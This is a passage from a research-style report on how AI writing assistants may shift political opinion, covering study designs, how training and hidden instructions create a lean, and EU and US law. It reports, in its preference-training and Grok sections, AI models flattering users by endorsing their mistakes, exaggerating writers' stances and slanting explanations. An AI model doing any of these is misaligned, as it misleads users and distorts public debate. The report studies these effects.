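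The population shift is 0.17 × 0.2 × 0.25 × (0.05 + 50 × 0.005) = 0.0026 standard deviations. If opinion were evenly divided, support would rise by about 0.1 percentage points. Readers account for five sixths of the effect because they far outnumber writers, but there is almost no evidence for the two numbers used for readers, 50 and 0.005.

If assistants had the full strength of the 2023 assistant, their effect did not fade, and b increased in proportion, the shift would be 16 times as large, or about 1.6 percentage points. The shift could be zero if some people's assistants favoured cars and others opposed them. These calculations ignore amplification through a social network, which would add uncertainty.

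### How long a shift lasts

Two short follow-ups suggest very different values for r. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 US adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Before writing about the second of three dilemmas, some participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while a control group read fixed AI-written considerations. The chatbots were instructed to support the person's reasoning without recommending a decision.

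Afterwards, the people who had talked to a chatbot gave more weight to personal priorities, such as achievement, relative to social ones (d = 0.37 to 0.51). All three chatbots moved people in the same direction, so their effects would add up across a population. But by the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the differences had shrunk to nearly zero.

The experiment had about 50 people in each group, so it could reliably detect only fairly large effects, even with a baseline questionnaire. Its initial estimates may therefore be too high, and it could have missed a remaining shift of 0.2.

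By contrast, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that shifts in moral judgement were still present 14 to 16 days after short persuasive conversations, though the follow-up reached only 47 people. If both results hold, this may be because an argument can convince someone, while a chatbot that only helps with reasoning temporarily changes what is on their mind. Autocomplete could have either effect.

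A randomised experiment shows that AI's effects on writing can also outlast a session. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, some of them with access to AI. A week later, all of them wrote without AI, and the students who had previously had access wrote essays with better style and relevance. The researchers measured learning, so the experiment doesn't show whether shifts in opinion would also last, but the same design could test this.

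### What repeated exposure adds

If each session adds a shift of δ, and a fraction q of the accumulated shift survives until the next session, the total shift approaches δ/(1 − q). With δ = 0.05 and q = 0.25, it levels off at about 0.07, only slightly more than after one session. With q = 0.9, it reaches 0.5. How much of the shift persists between sessions can therefore matter more than the size of any single shift, at least if people don't get used to the suggestions.

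The clearest experimental evidence that AI influence builds up comes from a task with no political content. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed participants groups of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Participants then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. Half of the groups were more sad, but the AI classified about 65% of them that way.

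The researchers focused on the answers people gave before seeing the AI's verdict on each group. People called 49.9% of the groups sad at baseline, 50.7% in the first block of trials with the AI, and 61.4% in the last, after 300 trials in all. By then they had moved about three quarters of the way to the AI's level of bias and had learned to apply the bias by themselves. Bias did not grow in this way among comparison participants, who saw other people's verdicts instead.

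People judging faces they saw for half a second have little other information. Someone writing about the death penalty has existing views, friends and news to counter the suggestions, so the influence would probably build up more slowly and might stop growing sooner. The experiment also gave people in one session the exposure that a writing assistant would spread over months.

Researchers have begun to run studies over several weeks, though with chat instead of autocomplete. In the *Talk2AI* (2026) dataset, each participant discussed one topic, such as climate change, with the same randomly assigned model over four weeks. *Talk2AI* notes that most earlier studies measured attitudes immediately after a single conversation.

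In *Tailored to you* (2026), people repeatedly asked an AI for relationship advice. Many changes in their attitudes towards the AI and towards seeking advice appeared whether or not it personalised its answers. The researchers suggest that repeated exposure may have caused these changes. Answering the same questions several times could also produce changes in every group, so it would be important to add a group that never used the AI. None of these studies measures how months of slanted autocomplete affect political attitudes.

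### The sample problem

A field study must be able to detect small effects, and detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. The rule of thumb is 16/d² people per group, where d is the true effect in standard deviations. With n people in each group, the standard error of the difference between the two group averages is √(2/n) standard deviations. The true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors for an 80% chance of passing the usual significance test, so d = 2.8 × √(2/n), which gives n ≈ 16/d².

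Detecting an opinion shift of 0.2 standard deviations (d = 0.2) takes about 400 people per group, and a shift a tenth that size takes about 40,000 per group, or 80,000 in total. A baseline survey cuts the number needed by about half if people's earlier and later answers correlate at 0.7.

A larger sample won't correct a biased comparison, however. On an evenly divided yes-or-no question, d = 0.02 is a difference of one percentage point. If supporters in one group are slightly more willing to answer the survey, and so make up 51% of its respondents instead of 50%, the researchers will find an effect of that size where none exists.

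### Switching suggestions on and off

A provider could avoid many of these problems with a holdout, in which randomly chosen users get no suggestions for some months. It could then compare their survey answers with those of other users to measure the effect of offering the feature to its users. Companies already have the users and software to do this, but they would need to collect the survey answers.

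In the car example, the lasting effect on an average weekly user would be 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0025 standard deviations, which would take about 2.6 million survey responses per group to detect. A study of only people who write about the issue would need 6,400 responses per group to detect an immediate effect of 0.05 standard deviations.

But suggestions can influence what people write about, so limiting the analysis to people who wrote about cars would risk post-treatment bias. The provider would have to randomise at the moment someone starts on the topic, before the first suggestion appears.

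Comparing users with a holdout group that gets no suggestions also misses opinion shifts that spread from person to person. People in the holdout group still read other people's assisted posts, and many will open a chatbot in another tab. If most of the effect comes from reading assisted posts, both groups will shift together, and the small difference between them will understate the effect. Randomising whole workplaces or towns would capture more of the spread, but would require a much larger study.

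The effect on privacy depends on what the company measures. To measure expressed opinion, it would have to classify the politics of private emails and drafts, though it could do this on users' own devices and collect only group totals. Surveying people's attitudes is less intrusive because they can decline to answer, but a company that experiments on political views should also ask for consent to the experiment.

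Researchers need less cooperation from the company to study a staggered launch, in which a feature reaches some countries before others. They can compare how opinion changes in each country using ordinary polls, without access to anyone's drafts. Corpus and colleagues used such a gap to study petitions on Change.org, though they measured text and signatures, not attitudes. The design identifies the effect of early access, including some of the spread to readers, provided that opinion in the countries would otherwise have moved in parallel.

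Elections and other events can easily break that assumption. Zu found that when the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump, Americans' political messages to chatbots became more opinionated and more extreme, while messages from elsewhere showed no comparable change. A writing feature launched in the US that week would have seemed to polarise people. Surveying millions of people wouldn't fix this, because everyone in a country lives through the same events, but launching the feature in many regions at different times would help.

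Withdrawing a feature creates a similar opportunity, and LinkedIn's removal of "enhance your post" in July 2026 looks like one. But Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the company announced the removal together with the proofreading tool, the slop button and stronger bot detection. According to Engadget's *LinkedIn is testing a 'seems like AI slop' reporting tool*, better detection should also lead feeds to recommend fewer AI-generated posts. The average post could therefore change because the platform showed different posts, even if each author wrote as before.

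Few people may have used the feature, since Dataconomy had earlier reported lower-than-expected uptake of LinkedIn's assistant for refining posts. Comparing its former users with similar people who never used it would reduce some of these problems, but would require LinkedIn's records of who used it. Even without these problems, removing the tool would test only the effect of stopping, so it would miss any permanent change in attitudes that had already happened.

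### Recruiting writers directly

Researchers can run an encouragement experiment without a provider's help. They invite a random half of the participants to use an assistant, perhaps with a free subscription and a short lesson, and survey everyone later. Dividing the difference in average attitudes between the two groups by the difference in their rates of use gives the effect on people who took up the assistant because of the offer. If 50% of the invited group and 30% of the others use it, and their average attitudes differ by 0.01 standard deviations, the estimated effect is 0.01/0.2 = 0.05 standard deviations.

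This method raises few privacy concerns, because people know they are in a study and need share only their survey answers. But it requires a much larger sample, because people who don't follow their assignment dilute the effect. Detecting that difference of 0.01 would take 160,000 people per group, 25 times as many as if everyone followed their assignment. The method also assumes that the offer affects attitudes only through assisted writing. Someone with a free chatbot subscription will probably ask it about the news too, and the estimate would then mix the two influences. The estimate also doesn't apply to enthusiasts who would have used the assistant regardless.

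A panel survey linked to donated logs gives much more detailed evidence. Participants answer the same questions every few months and share records of their prompts, the suggestions they saw and what they kept. Researchers can then test whether participants' views moved towards the suggestions only on the issues they wrote about. They could also measure how often contested questions come up and use that figure in place of the weakest assumption in the car example.

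The logs alone can't establish the cause, though. Someone who is becoming more critical of cars may write critical prompts and get critical suggestions in return. People who donate their logs may also differ from those who refuse, and may become more careful about what they type.

This design poses a greater privacy risk than any of the others. A year of prompts can include medical worries, employers' documents and emails from people who never agreed to take part. Software on the participant's device could remove everything except assisted text on chosen topics, and let the participant check what remains before sending it. A later section covers researchers' legal rights to such data.

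To measure effects on readers, researchers can randomise texts instead of people. The registered trial *AI in Writing* randomly assigns one author's social media posts to different treatments, and followers don't know which treatment each post received. Random assignment prevents bias that could arise if the author used AI mainly for certain topics. Because the trial has only one author, its results may not apply to other writers, and people can engage with a post without agreeing with it. A larger trial could recruit many authors and survey their followers, but if each follower saw posts from several treatments, researchers couldn't measure the effect of reading only assisted posts for months.

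The most informative feasible study would probably combine an encouragement experiment with a panel and donated logs. Randomly inviting some people to use an assistant would create a fair comparison, and researchers could check the logs to see whether the assistants leaned to one side on the survey issues. If they didn't, finding no shift in opinion would show only that there was little slant to pass on.

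## How training and product instructions produce a lean

A writing assistant can acquire a lean at four stages. Developers first train a model on huge amounts of text, mostly from the web (pretraining). Next they train it on example answers to typical requests, and then on judgements about which of two answers is better. Finally, the company that builds the product writes hidden instructions that the model receives with each user's request.

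Most of the evidence about training comes from small open models, because their developers release the training data and sometimes the intermediate versions. The companies behind the most popular assistants generally keep both private.

### Political text in the training data

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled documents from the training data of three open models and used language models to label each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Only about 5% of the pretraining documents had a political slant, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset.

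| Model and stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| OLMo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| OLMo 3, example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| OLMo 3, preference data | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

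The true imbalance may be larger, because in a test on news articles the labelling method recognised 75% of the right-leaning ones but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. The overall ratio of two to one may also not hold on every issue, since the left-leaning texts covered minority rights and renewable energy more, while the right-leaning texts covered taxes, Christianity and gun laws more.

To compare the models' stances with those in the data, the researchers had the models respond to 239 statements from European voting advice websites, covering eight policy issues such as migration and welfare. They also scored how far the documents in each dataset supported or opposed each policy. The scores for models and data correlated at 0.88 on average, but the correlation was not significant for Pythia, which gave many invalid answers.

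This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it rests on eight issues and the pretraining datasets had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another. A model's stances would probably match another developer's data almost as well as its own. Similar data is a plausible reason models from different companies lean the same way. To show that the data causes the lean, researchers would have to retrain a model on data with a different political mix.

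OLMo 3's stances already pointed in the same direction before it was trained on any example answers. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) likewise found that models that had only been pretrained made mostly left-leaning policy recommendations for the United States, though their skew was generally milder than that of chatbots. Later training may therefore strengthen a lean that begins in pretraining. However, these pretrained models follow instructions poorly, and their inconsistent answers pull the average towards neutral, which could make their lean look weaker than it is.

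*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that later training would push models further left because the goals developers train for, such as avoiding harm, overlap with left-leaning principles. The argument is philosophical, and it can explain at most the part of the lean that later training adds.

### Example answers

Training on example answers can change a model's stances quickly. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tested four small models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families at regular intervals during training. The researchers asked 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o label each answer as supportive, opposed or neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the labels and agreed with 92% of them.

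The researchers compared two popular collections of example answers. WildChat contains real people's conversations with GPT-3.5, and 72% of its answers on the tested topics were neutral. Alpaca contains tasks and answers generated by a language model, and 67% of its answers on those topics were supportive. When they trained the same Llama model on each collection, WildChat raised the share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, while Alpaca raised the share of supportive ones by 15 points. With WildChat, nearly all of the change came in the first tenth of the training.

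The starting model was the same, so the choice of collection must have caused the difference. This is better causal evidence than the correlation for pretraining data, though the collections also differ in length, style and types of request, any of which could have contributed.

Nobody assembled either collection to teach political views. WildChat's neutrality probably comes from GPT-3.5, which tended to answer cautiously, so models trained on WildChat pick up GPT-3.5's habits. This is a second way that developers who reuse each other's output can end up with similar leans. The pattern may extend to larger commercial models. Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 post by Josh Engels and three co-authors reporting that example answers also drive the safety behaviour of Google's Gemini.

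### How preference training enlarges a small preference

In preference training, raters compare pairs of answers. Developers usually then train a reward model, which gives any answer a score (its reward, r) intended to predict what raters would prefer. The standard assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, links the scores to the raters' choices:

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

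If A's reward is 0.2 higher than B's, raters prefer A about 55% of the time, which is barely a preference at all.

Developers then adjust the assistant to earn high rewards, but subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They maximise

average reward − β × KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities of the answers are from the starting ones, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the short derivation of the best solution. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another no longer improves the total. This requires log(new probability / starting probability) to equal r/β plus a constant that is the same for every answer. The new probability of an answer is therefore proportional to

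starting probability × exp(r/β)

For two answers, the constant cancels:

new odds of A against B = starting odds × exp((r_A − r_B)/β)

Suppose people ask a model for posts about the plan for Hanna's market square, and half of the posts it writes favour the plan. Raters prefer those posts by 55 to 45, which corresponds to a reward of 0.2 compared with 0 for the others. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a favourable post by exp(0.2/0.1) = exp(2), or about 7.4. The share of favourable posts rises from 50% to about 88%, a much stronger lean than the raters' own preference.

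The penalty stops the model from writing in favour every time. At 50:50, the average reward is 0.100 and there is no penalty. At 100:0, the reward is 0.200 but the penalty is 0.069, leaving a total of 0.131. At 88:12, the total is 0.143, the highest possible.

The result depends on the starting probabilities as well as β. The table shows the share of favourable posts after training, with the same reward gap of 0.2:

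| Favourable posts before training | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 88% | 98% |
| 20% | 40% | 65% | 93% |
| 1% | 3% | 7% | 36% |

Unless the penalty is very weak, preference training influences the model most on issues where it was undecided. It also can't produce a stance that the starting model never expresses, which is one reason the earlier stages matter.

### Why real training departs from the formula

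The example treats all favourable posts as equally good. Real posts on the same side earn very different rewards, and because the formula is exponential, the few with the highest rewards can dominate the result. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) point out in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that this can even reverse the shift. Suppose one opposing post in 20 earns a reward of 0.6 and the rest earn slightly less than 0, so that opposing posts still average 0. Raters still prefer the typical favourable post, but with β = 0.1 the formula now gives 26 posts in favour of the plan for every 74 against it.

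Developers can also only approximate the optimum. They train reward models on a limited number of comparisons, and the assistant may be unable to represent the ideal probabilities. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that when β is small, training can then concentrate on a few high-scoring outputs and lose most of the variety the penalty was meant to protect.

The training method also makes a large difference. Bhatia and colleagues generated pairs of opposing answers to 9,453 prompts and marked the supportive answer in each pair as better. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses a reward model and the penalty described above, left the share of supportive answers on immigration unchanged. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the pairs without a separate reward model, raised it by 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. A third method, SimPO, raised it by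 0.15. PPO had more effect when the researchers lowered β, as the formula predicts.

The researchers describe the change in stance from ordinary preference data as minimal. They say this is because the better and worse answers in each pair usually differ in length, tone or style, and rarely in stance. But after training on the popular UltraFeedback dataset, the share of answers supporting climate action rose by 20 percentage points with PPO and 27 with SimPO. Across three methods and three topics, the share of neutral answers fell every time, by 5 to 24 points.

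These results also don't fit the explanation perfectly. PPO moved answers on immigration by 11 points with ordinary pairs but not at all with pairs that differed in stance, perhaps because the reward models or starting models differed. Raters' preferences about style could also affect stance. If raters like upbeat answers, and upbeat answers about a policy tend to support it, training will favour support even if no rater cares about the policy.

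### Whose preferences the reward models contain

If preference training pushed assistants to the left, reward models should favour left-leaning answers. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested whether seven open reward models, all from around 2023, matched the opinions of particular groups of Americans. Each model scored every possible answer to 493 questions from Pew surveys. Elle converted the scores into percentages and compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

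The models ranked the groups in a similar order (an average correlation of 0.67). They best matched people from the South and people with less formal education, and they matched people with more extreme political ideologies relatively poorly, which doesn't look like the profile of a typical left-wing activist.

The method may favour some groups for a reason unrelated to their views. A reward model that scores all the answers about equally produces nearly even percentages, which will resemble the responses of any group whose members disagree among themselves. The results are therefore evidence against the simple explanation that models adopt their raters' left-wing views, but they don't establish that reward models favour Southern opinions.

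Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, so its preferences don't come only from raters. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models score every word in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama gave higher scores to words about individual achievement and independence, such as "freedom" (effect size d of about 0.4).

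The difference remained when the researchers trained reward models on both with identical preference data, and they traced it to the pretrained models. Preferring "freedom" to "love" is little evidence of a left or right lean, but the finding does mean that a company could recruit a politically balanced panel of raters and still get a reward model with a slant.

Preference training can also make an assistant agree with whoever is using it. Shapira and colleagues used reward models to score answers to factual questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, answers that endorsed the user's mistake earned a higher average reward than answers that corrected it. When the researchers generated several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward, increasing the number of candidates made agreement more common on those prompts and less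 common on the others.

An assistant that agrees with whatever the user thinks would strengthen posts both for and against the market square plan. This pattern is closer to the exaggeration in the UK study than a left-wing lean is. The similarity is only suggestive, because agreeing with a user's factual mistake is different from overstating their opinion.

### An attempt to remove the exaggeration

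Röttger and colleagues suspect that the exaggeration in their UK study comes from training on human preferences, since raters may like text that sounds confident, upbeat and well informed. They didn't test this, but in a third study they tried two ways of reducing the exaggeration. Each of 769 new writers got three AI paragraphs, one with no remedy and one with each remedy. The AI wrote all of them from bullet points, the input that had exaggerated opinions most. A panel of 2,543 readers then rated the paragraphs.

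The first remedy was to add a 113-word instruction telling the model that AI tends to make people's opinions seem more extreme, that most writers dislike this, and that it should preserve the writer's stance. With no intervention, AI made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme on a 100-point scale. With the instruction, the figure was 6.2, so most of the effect remained, and the small drop could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

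The second remedy used reward models in an unusual way, to match how extreme the writer's own paragraph would have seemed. The researchers trained one model on readers' ratings from the main study to predict how extreme a paragraph would seem, and another to predict this for the writer's own paragraph from the writer's bullet points. The assistant then wrote ten candidate paragraphs, and the software picked the one whose predicted extremity was closest to the writer's, penalizing exaggeration more than toning down.

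This cut the exaggeration by 54.6%, to 3.4 points. A likely reason it worked better than the instruction is that it supplied an estimate of how strong the writer's opinion was, which the bullet points leave out. The second reward model had learned from 3,378 examples what people with similar bullet points tended to write.

The share of writers who strictly preferred the AI paragraph to their own fell from 58.9% to 48.8%. The selected paragraphs also gave writers less of what they wanted from the assistant. The gains in apparent confidence and clarity each shrank by about 27%, and the gain in apparent knowledge shrank by 17%.

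Readers seem to judge confidence and extremity partly from the same words. "The council must close the square" sounds both certain and one-sided, while "on balance, I'd probably close it" sounds neither. Across the ratings, apparent extremity correlated 0.60 with confidence, 0.52 with clarity and 0.28 with knowledge. The more strongly a quality correlated with extremity, the more of it the selection removed. Writers object to seeming extreme but like the confident prose that comes with it, so a company that trained its assistant on these writers' choices would reward the more exaggerated version.

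But the trade-off may be less severe than the study suggests. A correlation of 0.60 means that extremity and confidence share only 36% of their variation, so some paragraphs should state a moderate view with confidence. The software selected for stance alone, but a developer could instead choose the clearest candidate among those that stay close to the writer's position. Part of the drop in preference might also come from generating candidates in sets of five, which could produce worse paragraphs than generating them one at a time. Picking one of the ten candidates at random for a comparison group would have tested that.

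### One guideline in X's hidden instructions

A company can also introduce a lean through the instructions it gives a model, without retraining it. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis and colleagues told Gemma to hold liberal or conservative views, and its edits to people's posts shifted accordingly, as expected. They also examined a real product whose instructions don't mention any political position.

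X, formerly Twitter, has an "Explain this post" button that prompts its AI model Grok to give background on a post. The company has published Grok's instructions for this task, including four guidelines for a good answer. The researchers sent these instructions to Grok through xAI's developer interface, with links to 78 posts about abortion, half of them pro-choice and half pro-life. Grok wrote three one-sentence claims about each post and did this five times, producing 1,170 claims in total. GPT-5.4 then labelled each claim as pro-choice, pro-life or neutral.

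For pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the post's side and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported the post's side and 4% opposed it. In the researchers' statistical model, Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one (95% credible interval 9 to 38). It was also 4 points more likely to contradict a pro-choice post than a pro-life one (interval 1 to 8).

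These gaps alone don't prove that Grok favours one side, since the pro-life posts might have contained more claims that Grok could back up with evidence. The researchers therefore repeated the test with the same posts, leaving out one guideline at a time. The guideline that mattered was to give "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", while remaining objective. ("Based" is internet slang for being unapologetic about one's views.) Including it widened the gap in support by 20 points (interval 11 to 28) and the gap in opposition by 5 (interval 2 to 8). Without it, neither gap was statistically significant.

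Among the other guidelines, one to provide directly relevant context made neutral claims more common, and one to provide scientific evidence made them less common. Neither significantly increased both gaps.

Because the posts and the judge stayed the same throughout, this is good evidence that the guideline caused most of the lean in the test. If GPT-5.4 consistently mistook some neutral claims for pro-life ones, the error would largely cancel out in a comparison of results with and without the guideline. But it wouldn't if the guideline led Grok to write more of the claims that GPT-5.4 mislabels. That is possible, because the line between neutral and partisan claims is hard to draw here. The researchers' examples for the judge include some medical statements labeled as taking a side, such as one that a fetus is unlikely to feel pain before the end of the sixth month.

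The audit covers one topic, and the posts date from 2016. It reproduced the feature through the developer interface, so the live button could behave differently. It also examined explanations for readers, so it is indirect evidence about writing assistants, although those assistants run on similar hidden instructions.

The guideline doesn't mention abortion, so X may not have intended this effect. A general instruction to challenge mainstream views could favour conservative positions on every issue, or whichever side is less conventional, which might be the left on some economic questions. Running the same test on gun control, migration and taxes, with human judges, would show which it does.

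## What laws and company policies require

Neither the European Union nor the United States has a law that forbids a writing assistant from having an unintended lean. Some rules address part of the problem, for example by requiring companies to mark AI text or assess risks to public debate. Others apply only to deliberate slant, or only when the government is the customer. OpenAI and Anthropic have policies that go further than these laws, but the tests of political bias they published in 2025 don't measure how a model changes text the user has already written.

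### What the AI Act covers

Tsirtsis and colleagues, including the Oxford law scholar Sandra Wachter, argue in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* that the biased edits they measured are problematic but legal. The University of Oxford's headline, *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation*, is more definite than the paper, which leaves several of the legal questions open.

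The paper also describes the EU's AI Act as not yet in force. It has been in force since August 2024, and its duties start in stages:

| Provision | Who has to comply | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on manipulative techniques (Article 5) | Providers and professional users of any AI system | 2 February 2025 |
| Documentation (Article 53) | Developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025; 2027 for older models |
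| Systemic risk (Article 55) | Developers of the most capable models | 2 August 2025; 2027 for older models |
| Marking and disclosing AI text (Article 50) | Providers and professional users | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses, including elections (Annex III) | Providers and professional users | 2 August 2026 in the original Act |

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 at the latest, and giving existing systems more time to mark their output. The high-risk date matters little here because few writing assistants would count as high-risk.

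The most obvious rule to check is the ban on manipulation in Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which Tsirtsis and colleagues don't discuss. It covers subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that materially distort people's behaviour. The distortion can be the system's objective or just its effect, so a company can't escape the ban merely by saying that it meant no harm. But the technique has to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Autocomplete suggestions are hard to call subliminal because they are visible on the screen, even if writers don't notice the slant. It would also be hard to show that a slightly more favourable opinion of nuclear power significantly harmed anyone.

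Article 53 requires developers to document how they trained and tested a model. Tsirtsis and colleagues find it unclear whether this obliges them to check for slanted editing. The annex on what the documentation must contain lists methods for detecting "identifiable biases" in the training data, but only "where applicable", and it doesn't mention political bias. The full documentation goes to regulators who request it, so users wouldn't see any warning in it.

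### Systemic risk and the code of practice

Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. Tsirtsis and colleagues think biased editing is unlikely to count as one, because the Act associates systemic risk with things like disinformation and discriminatory content. Those examples come from a recital, an explanatory passage that isn't binding by itself. The Act's definition is broader and includes foreseeable harm to fundamental rights or "society as a whole" that can spread at scale. A slant shared by millions of posts could arguably meet that definition.

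However, the definition also requires the risk to be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. In the paper's results, Ministral 3 8B, a small model, reversed far more posts than the newer GPT-5.6 Luna. If weaker models have the problem too, and sometimes have it worse, it doesn't look like a risk of advanced capabilities, and I expect a regulator would have trouble showing otherwise.

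The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. The code lists four risks that signatories must always assess, including harmful manipulation, which it describes as the "strategic distortion" of behaviour or beliefs. It also mentions influence that people can't reasonably detect. That fits slanted autocomplete well, but "strategic" hardly describes a slant that arises by accident in training. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, so a company could add slanted editing, but the code doesn't clearly require this.

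### Elections and labels

The Act treats AI systems as high-risk if they are "intended to be used for influencing" an election or how people vote. Their providers must manage risks, test for bias and allow human oversight. Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that the rule doesn't apply to LinkedIn's offer to improve posts, because its purpose wasn't to change votes. They add that the rule might apply if research showed that such tools do influence voting. That seems doubtful, because the rule depends on the use the provider intends, as shown by its instructions and advertising. Evidence of an effect wouldn't change the intended use, though the rule could apply to a company that knew of the effect and started selling it to campaigns.

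The rules on AI text come closer to covering everyday writing. Article 50(4) requires organisations to disclose when text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest was generated or manipulated by AI. The duty doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. It also covers only professional users, so Hanna wouldn't have to disclose anything when she posts about the market square on her town's forum.

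Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI output in a form that software can detect, but exempts tools for standard editing and tools that don't substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. This exemption depends on stance fidelity, or whether the assisted text keeps the writer's position. A tool that only fixes Hanna's commas is exempt, but it arguably has to mark its output if it also turns her lukewarm support into enthusiasm. The provider would have to notice that change to know that the exemption didn't apply. Even then, the mark would show that AI had changed the text but not in which direction, and a label may not make the text less persuasive.

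### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets its strictest rules for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, a group that includes LinkedIn and X. Article 34 requires them to assess systemic risks from the design and use of their services, including their algorithms. They must do this every year and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must also take reasonable measures against the risks and, under Article 37, pay for an annual independent audit.

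Tsirtsis and colleagues aren't sure that judges would count biased edits as a systemic risk, because the edits don't seem to violate human rights or to be disinformation, which has to be false or misleading. This reading looks too narrow. The Act separately lists negative effects on civic discourse and elections, which don't have to involve anything illegal or false. A button that moved millions of posts towards one side of a debate could have such an effect.

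The large shifts in average opinion come from simulations, and the researchers agree that no one has yet established a causal link to civic discourse or voting. Until someone does, a platform could assess the risk, conclude that it is small, and still comply with the law.

The DSA also leaves out most writing assistants. If Hanna uses an editing button on LinkedIn, the edit is part of a very large platform's service. If she pastes her draft into a chatbot and copies the result back, these duties don't apply to the chatbot, even if the same model makes the same edit. They don't apply to autocomplete in her email either. A chatbot's search function may count as a search engine, but asking the chatbot to improve a post isn't a search.

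Article 40 could help researchers collect the missing evidence, because it lets vetted researchers request internal data from very large platforms to study systemic risks. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. The procedure has been open since 29 October 2025. A research team could ask a platform for posts before and after AI editing, which would be much better evidence than running old Twitter posts through a model. The platform can object that the request would expose trade secrets or weaken its security. For chatbots and email, researchers depend on volunteers, who can get a copy of their data under EU data protection law and donate it.

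Enforcement is uncertain as well. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite a report that all the platforms had dropped a voluntary commitment to help fund an independent body for researchers' data access. The Commission has acted in some cases, though. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data.

### The US order on neutral AI

The United States regulates political slant in AI mainly through federal purchasing. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only language models built according to two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", they must be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as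 DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

The order places no duty on companies that don't sell to the government, and it says the federal government should be hesitant to regulate how AI models work in the private market. It also creates no rights that a private person can enforce, so an American in Hanna's position couldn't use it to complain about a slanted suggestion.

It also says that developers must not "intentionally encode" partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. An unintended lean doesn't break that rule. The broader requirement that the tool be neutral might cover it, but the word "manipulate" again suggests intent.

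Vendors can comply with the neutrality principle partly by disclosing the model's hidden instructions. Researchers could trace Grok's lean on abortion to one guideline because X had published the instructions. But nobody could have predicted the lean just by reading them, so disclosure is most useful to people who are prepared to run experiments.

### What agencies now ask of vendors

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) is a memo from the head of the White House budget office on how agencies must carry out the executive order. Since 11 December 2025, every new federal purchase of a language model has had to include terms on the two principles, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The memo expires after two years unless the office extends it. It exempts national security systems but encourages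 agencies to apply it to them too.

Vendors must supply at least an acceptable use policy, a description of the model, guidance for users, and a way for users to report biased output. An agency can ask for more, including hidden instructions and the results of bias evaluations. The memo's example of such an evaluation uses pairs of prompts on political topics. Agencies must also ask about models built into other software, which should include the writing tools in an office suite.

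Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The minimum documents don't have to include a measurement of political slant, so an agency that requests only those documents may never receive one.

Individual agencies have since added their own instructions. The Department of Energy (2026) sent guidance to its contracting staff in May, and *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports a similar Pentagon memo from October.

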